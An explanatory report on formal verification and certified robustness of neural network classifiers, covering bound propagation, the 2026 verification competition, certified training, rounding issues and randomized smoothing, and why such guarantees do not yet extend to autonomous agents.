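# Robustness guarantees for neural networks in perception, and why they do not yet cover agents

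## What a function-based guarantee is, and what an agent would need

A neural network that classifies images can assign an image to a different class after a change too small for a person to notice. Since 2017 researchers have adapted formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, to such networks. Successful verification produces a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour or, in some methods, a statistical bound on it. Most certificates are function-based guarantees, which cover the network alone, as a fixed map from inputs to outputs. Cars, aircraft and robots contain such networks, but the people around them want to know, for instance, whether a car will hit anyone. A proof that it won't would be an agent-level guarantee, which covers what a system causes over time.

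### The verification question

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, describes a neural network as a function f from n numbers to m numbers. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, n is 3,072, because each pixel has three colour values. The m outputs are scores, one per class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x). The network computes these scores through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, and f is fixed after that.

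An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that alters the network's decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede that this case is rather artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs. Testing can find such inputs but cannot rule them out, because there are too many altered images to try. If each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may go up one brightness step, go down one, or stay the same, there are more than 10^1465 altered images.

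A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, therefore works on a question of a fixed form, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output:

for every x: if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) satisfies the postcondition.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers, in which an instance consists of a network, one such property and a time limit. For each instance, the verifier proves the property, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

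A toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows what a proof looks like. It has two inputs and computes z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), then z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2z2), and then the scores y1 = z3 and y2 = −2z3 − z4. The property to prove is that y1 is at least as large as y2 for all inputs between −1 and 1. It holds because ReLU never returns a negative number, so z3 and z4 are at least zero, which makes y1 at least zero and y2 at most zero.

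Larger networks rarely offer such a shortcut, and verifiers use different methods to handle them. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. On the toy network, an exact method in the survey divides the square of inputs into pieces on which the network is linear, and certifies the whole square. An approximate method certifies 94.3% of it after one round of refinement. Both methods are sound, but the approximate one leaves the remaining 5.7% undecided, although the property holds there too. In the worst case, however, the computation an exact method needs grows exponentially.

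Soundness is also hard to ensure in practice because many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, while computers run networks with finite precision. In their verification contest, Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but they still had to tighten the rules in 2026. Earlier contests had accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. The organisers now check inputs without tolerance, but they admit that whether a counterexample very close to a boundary counts as valid may still depend on the details of the computation.

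Local robustness is the most studied property in neural network verification. Its precondition is that an altered image x′ lies within a distance ε of a given image x, and its postcondition is that the network still gives x′ the correct label, y. The altered images that meet the precondition form the perturbation set, which depends on how distance is measured. For example, suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. If every pixel is raised by 0.1, the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel, is 0.1. The L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.2. If only one pixel is raised, by 0.2, both distances are 0.2. A perturbation set of L2 radius 0.2 therefore contains both altered images, while one of L-infinity radius 0.1 contains only the first.

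Each image has a largest radius at which local robustness still holds. For one photograph of a "keep right" sign in the survey, a search method proved robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.463 and put the upper limit at about 3. The method did not determine where between those two distances the largest radius lies. The proof covers only that photograph and images within the proven distance of it, not other pictures of the same sign.

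### Darwiche's distinction and the FUN2MODEL project

The term "function-based" comes from *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017), a paper about artificial intelligence in general. It distinguishes two ways of getting a computer to find a dog and a hat in a photograph. The model-based approach writes down knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it, using logic or probability. The function-based approach fits a function from pixels to answers. Darwiche granted that fitting functions had worked better than most researchers expected on certain tasks. He did not claim that functions are too weak in principle, since any behaviour amounts to some map from inputs to outputs. He considered it an open question whether that map is compact enough to write down and whether it can be estimated from data.

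Marta Kwiatkowska, co-author of the survey above, used the same two words in the title of a research project on guarantees, FUN2MODEL. According to the University of Oxford, it began on 1 October 2019 as a five-year project with £2.4m from the European Research Council. The project's objective, recorded in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, states that existing work on robustness is "limited to simple properties and function-based perception tasks that learn data associations". It adds that collaboration between people and artificial agents needs models of decision making, control and coordination that go well beyond perception. A later progress report on CORDIS, *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, cites Uber's fatal accident among the failures that prompted concern and lists four aims: to develop ways of proving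 safety, robustness and fairness for complex decisions based on machine learning, to model groups of agents as games, to make the reasoning compositional (so that proofs about parts combine into a proof about the whole), and to test the methods on case studies.

Darwiche's distinction concerns how someone builds a system, whereas a guarantee is model-based if its proof is about an explicit model of the agent and its environment, with the network as one part. A function-based system can therefore have a model-based guarantee. For example, an engineer could steer a car with one large fitted function and still prove such a guarantee, provided that someone has written down how the car and the road behave.

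"Simple properties" describes the field less well today than it did in 2019. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark on whether a controller keeps a small drone stable and another on safety certificates for control systems. For the drone, the benchmark's designers replaced the physics of flight with a small neural network that approximates it, so the verifier still analyses a single function. Ladner and colleagues list the drone benchmark at 275 parameters and six inputs, and the safety-certificate benchmark at no more than about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. The largest image classifier in the same competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Verifiers can handle some questions about behaviour, but the networks involved are far too small to process a photograph.

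### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The rest of the project's complaint, that perception tasks "learn data associations", uses a term from causal inference. An association is a statistical link between inputs and labels in data. (In object tracking, "data association" means matching new detections to existing tracks, which this report calls track matching.) *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) places association at the bottom of three levels, below intervention and counterfactuals. A footnote lists Darwiche's "function-fitting" as another name for inference at the bottom level.

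*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example that illustrates all three. A network is trained to brake using recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

At the level of association, the question is how likely the driver is to be braking given that the light is on, written P(brake | light on). The recordings show that this probability is high. At the level of intervention, the question is how likely the driver would be to brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, written P(brake | do(light on)). The light is an effect of braking, so switching it on does not affect whether the driver brakes, but the recordings alone do not show this because nobody in them tampered with the light. A counterfactual question is about how something that did happen might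 have gone differently. If the driver braked while a pedestrian was crossing, would the driver have braked at that moment had the pedestrian stayed on the pavement? No experiment can rerun the moment, so the answer requires a model of how the driver decides. Pearl holds that information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower level but not the reverse, and that no amount of passive observation is enough to answer a question about intervention.

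A network that treats the brake light as the cause of braking predicts recorded driving well but drives badly. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out expert moves better than the one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also report a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues that compared networks with and without the car's recent path as input. The network with the path had a lower prediction error (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts vary too much between runs to prove much alone, but the distances and the Pong scores also show worse performance with the extra input.

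A local robustness certificate would not expose the fault. A small L-infinity perturbation set around a frame with the light off contains no image in which the light is clearly on. A network that brakes only for the light can therefore give the same output on every image in the set and pass. If the correct output for that frame is "do not brake", the certificate is valid even though the network is unfit to drive.

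Pearl's argument is about the limits of learning from passive data, not about neural networks as such. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) at the level of association and multi-armed bandits (programs that try out actions and record the payoff) at the level of intervention. The remedy of de Haan and colleagues was likewise to let the imitator act, or to ask the expert about selected situations. Learning from its own actions can give an agent the missing information about causes, but it does not provide a proof.

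### What an agent adds to a function

Suppose the network's output controls the car's brakes. Braking changes the car's speed, which changes the next camera image the network receives. This is a closed loop. A set of test images fixed in advance no longer represents what the network will encounter, because the network's own decisions help determine its inputs. The camera also gives only a partial view, since a van may hide the pedestrian and an image does not show whether she intends to cross. She may step back when she notices the car, so her behaviour depends on the car's. The car also has a destination. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) characterises such systems by the goals they accomplish in unpredictable environments with little human intervention. The specification, the formal statement of what the system must do, needs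 to include a goal, because without one a car that never leaves its parking place would pass most safety tests.

Written out, local robustness is

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = y.

A simple version of "never collide" is

for every s₀ in S₀, all permitted b and w, and every t from 0 to T: sₜ is not in C,

where oₜ = h(sₜ, wₜ), aₜ = π(o₀, …, oₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ, wₜ).

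| Symbol in "never collide" | Meaning | What local robustness has instead |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, S₀ | the state of car and street at the start, and the set of permitted starts | one stored image x |
| t, T | the time step, and the last step that the proof covers | nothing |
| h | how the camera turns a state into an observation oₜ | nothing, since the image is given |
| π | the policy, the rule that turns observations into an action aₜ | the network f alone |
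| g | how the world moves on after an action | nothing |
| bₜ | what other road users do | nothing |
| wₜ | light, weather, sensor noise, road surface | the radius ε around x |
| C | the states in which the car touches someone | the label y |

The network f is part of π, but neither property implies the other. A car can classify every frame correctly and still crash because it is going too fast to stop, and it can misread a frame on an empty street without harm. Certifying each frame therefore does not prove that the drive is safe. "Never collide" also does not require the car to reach its destination. That would need a further clause, that sₜ enters some target set at some time t.

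Someone has to supply everything in the table's first column, and h is the hardest part, since it would have to describe what a camera records in any street the car may enter. A proof of "never collide" applies to g and h as written down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call such a result an abstract guarantee. It becomes an operational guarantee, which holds for the real machine, only if the assumptions linking the model to the world are true. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee labels. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concerned the model and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. These shares depend on the survey's selection and labelling, but the gap is wide, and they conclude that papers often leave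 the link between reliable perception and safety unstated.

The cases that follow run from local robustness towards "never collide", beginning with a small image classifier.

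## Proving that a small image classifier ignores pixel changes

The usual test case for local robustness is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. To certify a photograph that the network correctly labels "cat", the verifier must show that no permitted change lifts any of the nine other scores above the score for "cat". Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write this as a maximisation problem for each wrong class y′:

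worst margin for y′ = the maximum, over all permitted x′, of (score of y′ − score of y).

If all nine worst margins are negative, the label cannot change. Computing these maxima exactly takes a lot of computation, but the verifier only has to find an upper bound on each one and check that all nine bounds are negative.

### Bounding the output layer by layer

A network with two inputs shows how verifiers find such numbers. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

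h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The property to prove is that y is always below 2.5. (In a classifier, y would be a margin and the threshold would be zero.)

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it bounds each neuron separately.

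Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Write a for the number that enters a ReLU. Between a = −2 and a = 2, the graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises to 2. The straight line a/2 + 1 joins the two ends of this graph and never falls below it. Replacing both neurons by their lines gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The new limit is 3, which is lower than 4 because the x2 terms cancel, but it is still above 2.5. Both methods are forms of bound propagation, in which the verifier computes limits layer by layer until it reaches the output.

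The verifier can then split the problem into cases, a method known as branch and bound. If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is zero; otherwise, h1 equals x1 + x2. In the negative case, y is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so this case needs no further splitting. In the other case, the limit on y is still 3, so the verifier splits again, on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is positive, y equals 2·x1. If it is negative, y equals x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, which completes the proof. Splitting both neurons at the start would have given the same true maximum of 2, but computing a bound after each split reduced the number of cases from four to three.

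### Why the number of cases explodes

A verifier has to split a ReLU into cases only if its input can be either positive or negative, and in a small perturbation set many neurons have inputs of only one sign. For example, around the point (0.8, 0) with ε = 0.2, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.4 and 1.2. Both neurons are therefore linear there, and even interval arithmetic proves that y is at most 2.4.

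Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used this effect in Reluplex, an early verifier that delays splitting and first looks for neurons whose sign the bounds already determine. Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons. The paper also defines global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs in a whole region receive similar scores. A proof of global robustness would cover images that nobody has looked at, but it is much harder because a large region leaves more signs undetermined and the verifier must analyze two copies of the network, one for each input. Reluplex could prove it only for networks with a few dozen neurons.

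If the bounds leave the signs of n ReLU inputs undetermined, there can be up to 2^n cases to check. The collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex have 300 ReLUs each, so the worst case is about 2 × 10^90 cases. Running time depends heavily on the query. On one of these networks, queries with the same perturbation size took from 5 seconds to 10.6 hours.

Better programming is unlikely to remove the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Edoardo Manino built a benchmark for testing verifiers that shows the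 connection by turning formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive whenever any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a set of inputs that brings the first output to 1 and keeps the second at zero or below is a solution of the formula.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many instances are not hard. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables.

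Even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be too loose to replace splitting. In the toy network, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph is a triangle whose upper edge is the line a/2 + 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 and h2 are both 1, but the triangles allow each to be 1.5. A method that encloses each neuron in its own convex region therefore cannot prove an upper limit below 3, however long it runs. Salman, Yang and colleagues named the general form of this obstacle in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). A verifier can overcome it by splitting, or by adding constraints that link several neurons, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Semidefinite programming, a more demanding kind of optimisation, can capture some of these links, but the computation it needs rises steeply for deeper networks.

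When a verifier's bounds are loose, an image it fails to certify may still be robust. Maleki and Adibi tested two incomplete verifiers on a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One used linear relaxation and the other used semidefinite programming, which often failed to converge. The linear method certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite method 22%, and the two in sequence 36%. At most 48% could have been robust. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a fair comparison of two networks requires the same verifier and the same time limit for both.

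### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track.

The winner, as in every year from 2021 to 2025, was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. It runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors, adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the result, splits neurons, and adds constraints that link them. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the organisers recorded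 no wrong answers from the tool.

α,β-CROWN's success rate of 94% does not carry over to image classifiers in general. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Benchmark designers also choose which questions to ask. For three of the image benchmarks they removed instances that basic bound propagation could already prove, and for another they deliberately included instances on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time.

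One entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much the splits contribute, because it never splits. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a baseline that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation. It settled 1,551 instances, a little under half. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it found 120 of the 121 proofs that α,β-CROWN found.

The results of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers vary widely:

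| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

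The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network has the best record and the smallest networks have one of the worst. The vision transformers are small even for research models. Their designers cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The permitted change is 1/255, a single brightness step. Transformers are hard to verify because they multiply internal values together and pass them through smooth functions, which, unlike a ReLU, do not split into two straight pieces. The designers also excluded images for which simple methods could prove or disprove robustness.

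VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, consists of ReLUs and other operations that verifiers handle well. Its 18 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the 18 are near each extreme, or how large the changes are. When only one pixel can change, most of the early neurons keep fixed values and need no bounds. The perfect score therefore shows that α,β-CROWN can process a network of this size, but it is little evidence of whether VGG16 would withstand a visible change to the whole image.

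Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the overall winner, but the benchmark cannot confirm that these proofs are correct. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack succeeds, and no tool found a counterexample among the rest, so a program that always answered "robust" would have earned the same score. ACT received ten penalties on two other benchmarks.

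The traffic-sign networks use only +1 and −1 as weights to save computing power. No tool proved any of their 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

### Training networks for certification

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. Certified training also computes bounds over the perturbation set around each image and adjusts the weights to lower the worst margins those bounds allow. It usually computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat many times during training. Even crude bounds work fairly well on the resulting network.

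This training lowers accuracy, since the weights that keep the bounds tight are not the ones that best tell a cat from a dog. Most current methods therefore relax the requirement for tight bounds. MTL-IBP, for example, blends the interval-based error with the error on images that an attack has altered. Kaulen used it to train the networks in the table below, which he describes as state of the art. All are seven-layer convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

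| Permitted change | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives an upper limit on the share of images on which the network is robust. For example, the standard network at 2/255 is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the test images. Papers often report empirical robust accuracy instead, which is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the best available attacks. That figure is also an upper limit, since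 a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Ladner and colleagues give no attack results for these networks.

Raising the certified pixel change from 2/255 to 8/255, which is only about 3% of the brightness range, lowers the standard network's clean accuracy by 26 points and its certified accuracy by almost half. Anyone who wants certificates at that size has to accept a classifier that is wrong on about four in ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks are wrong on fewer than one in twenty.

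At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust. The verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network, so the ranges for the two networks overlap. Kaulen ran six networks in all, including two for a different set of images, and the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions. Those timeouts alone would take a single machine 35 days to run one after another.

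### How much depends on the training run

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured the effect of this randomness by training ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. They stopped each run once accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images.

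The accuracies of the ten networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a perturbation of 0.007, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second dataset, of photographs of the surface of Mars that may show frost, the standard deviation of certified robustness was smaller but still reached 11.8 points, compared with 0.198 points for accuracy. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness. The largest was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

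This is a good reason to distrust small gains in published tables, but the result is not directly comparable with those in the 11 papers. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and certified training might reduce the spread because it pushes every run towards tight bounds. The headline figure also comes from the perturbation size at which the average was near the middle of its range. At 0.006, where most images had certificates, the standard deviation was 22.3 points. The sample was also small, with ten networks and 100 images.

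A developer could train many networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning on the test set. To check whether a network's results carry over to other images, they split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311. The objection applies to predictions about new images, but the certificates remain valid because each is a proof about one finished network and one image, however the developer arrived at that network.

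### Real numbers and rounded ones

The bounds in the toy example hold for real numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the order of the additions can change with the hardware and the software library. The program that runs in a car therefore isn't exactly the function the verifier analysed.

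Rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when a margin is close to zero. Le and Cao cite a method by Jia and Rinard (2021) for finding counterexamples to robustness claims that ignore rounding. They also cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues (2025) that targets rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. In principle, a verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which finished third in 2026, say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

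Image rescaling, like rounding, can make the verified function differ from the program in use. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that software often rescales an image before the network receives it. This step usually lies outside the network file, so a specification for the network may implicitly use a different scale from the one the camera software uses.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of its 60 instances and received a penalty on the last, while NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight penalties. Some penalties may reflect a missing or invalid counterexample rather than a false proof, but users still have to trust a large and complicated program. The organisers' long-term goal is for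 every verifier to output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

### What the specification format allows

Local robustness has dominated the field partly because it is easy to state. Nobody can fully specify a cat detector, because that would require writing down which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Local robustness needs only a labelled photograph and a number ε, and it applies to any classifier.

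The competition's file format, VNN-LIB, reinforced this. According to Alberti and colleagues, it was designed with local robustness in mind. In its original version, a specification sets a lower and an upper limit for each input and then limits or compares the outputs. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 pairs of input limits. These can describe an L-infinity perturbation set exactly, since each pixel varies independently, but not an L2 set, in which a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Every CIFAR-10 result above uses L-infinity distance, whereas the statistical certificates used for larger classifiers mostly use L2.

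Researchers with other questions had to reshape their problems to fit the old format. One benchmark checks a network that predicts how electricity will flow through a power grid. The physical laws involve sines and cosines, which the format could not express, so the benchmark's designers built those formulas into the network. The verifier then only had to compare outputs with fixed limits. Another benchmark concerns database search. The original system used one network to choose which of several others should answer, and the designers replaced them all with a single larger network. The proof covers the replacement, so someone has to argue separately that the original behaves the same way.

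VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes several of these restrictions. It has a formal grammar and strict data types, and it allows nonlinear formulas and more than one network in a specification. A user can specify global robustness directly, with two copies of a network and a limit on how far their outputs may differ. Users can also specify that a new version of a network must stay close to the old one, or that raising an input must never lower the output.

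CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, offers a similar range, but users write the property in a general specification language and the software translates it for nine existing verifiers. To compare two networks, for example, it can join them into one larger network that computes the difference between their outputs, which an older verifier can bound.

So far the new format has changed the questions less than it could have. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition are still also available in the old format, and only 200 of the 3,618 instances across both tracks require the new one. α,β-CROWN settled all 200, while most of the other tools did not score on them.

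## Certifying a full-size image classifier with random noise

A deterministic verifier has to follow a perturbation set through every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels the network gives to noisy copies of an image, so it works on networks of any size. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which classifiers typically receive at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values. Lecuyer and colleagues used smoothing to build the first ImageNet classifier with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then worked out the largest radius the method can certify in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

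### The vote and the theorem

Let f be any classifier, and let x be an image with values between 0 and 1. To make a noisy copy of x, add to each value an independent random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to such a copy:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest.

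Suppose this class is A, that f returns A with probability at least p_A, and that it returns no other class with probability above p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that g also returns A for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, for example, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

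The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and an altered image x + δ has a cloud of the same shape, shifted by δ. The only known fact about f is that it labels 99% of the original cloud as A. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst f consistent with this fact, the one that labels as little as possible of the shifted cloud as A. This f can label only 1% of the original cloud as B, so the points it labels B must be those that are most common in the shifted cloud relative to the original. For normal noise, the ratio of a point's frequencies in the two clouds depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels everything beyond it as B.

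This reduces a problem in 150,528 dimensions to one dimension. The boundary must lie 1.16 from x for 1% of the cloud to fall beyond it. If δ has length 0.5, the centre of the shifted cloud is 0.66 short of the boundary, and f labels about 91% of that cloud A. A remains the majority label until δ reaches length 1.16, which puts the centre on the boundary. Any other f that labels 99% of the original cloud A does at least as well, so the radius of 1.16 holds for every such f.

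R is the largest radius that can be proved from the two probabilities alone, because the worst f consistent with them has a smoothed label that changes just beyond R. For a particular network, however, the label may stay the same far beyond R. Suppose the input is a single number, and f returns B in a band centered on x and A everywhere else. If just under half of the noisy copies land in the band, p_A is barely above one half and R is close to zero. But moving the input away from x in either direction makes the noisy copies miss the band more often, so g returns A everywhere.

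The theorem covers g, not f. A tiny change to the clean image may still make f misclassify it, so the guarantee is useful only if the deployed system also takes a vote over noisy copies of the image.

### Estimating the vote

Computing g exactly would require the label of every possible noisy copy, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. It uses the count to calculate a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence, and puts this limit into the formula. The procedure abstains if the limit is one half or less. The chance that it returns a false radius for a given image is at most 0.1%.

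If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A, the lower limit is 98.9% and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.15, close to the ideal 1.16. If only 100 copies were used and 99 received label A, the limit would be about 91% and the radius 0.67.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If f returns A with probability p, then n copies all receive label A with probability pⁿ. The lower limit on p after a unanimous vote is therefore the value at which pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. (Cohen and colleagues give the figure as 4σ, but by their own formula that would take about 218,000 copies.)

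| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence | The same with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before. Requiring higher confidence reduces the radius comparatively little. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, so a 0.1% error rate would allow up to 108 false certificates an hour on average. To keep the chance of any false certificate in that hour below 0.1%, each image would need an error rate of about one in 108 million. At that rate, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would still give a radius of 3.56σ.

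### Pixel changes and the number of dimensions

An L2 radius of 1 allows one input value to change across the whole brightness range, 100 values to change by about 25 grey levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8. If all 150,528 values change by the same amount, the L2 length of the change is √150,528, or about 388, times that amount. An L2 radius of 1.16 therefore contains an L-infinity perturbation set of radius 1.16/388, which is about 0.003, or three quarters of one grey level in 255, so changing every value by one grey level puts the image outside the certified set.

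On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, the factor is only about 55, so smoothing needs an L2 radius of 0.43 to cover an L-infinity change of 2/255. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) compares several smoothing methods, the best of which certifies 63.4% of images at radius 0.5. That is close to the 66.04% that Kaulen obtained at 2/255 with certified training and α,β-CROWN. A change of 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. The classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certify only 14% of images at 1.5, compared with Kaulen's 35.49% at 8/255. Later smoothing methods would probably narrow the gap.

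For an ImageNet-size image, certifying robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value would require an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies of the image, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the distance from black to white.

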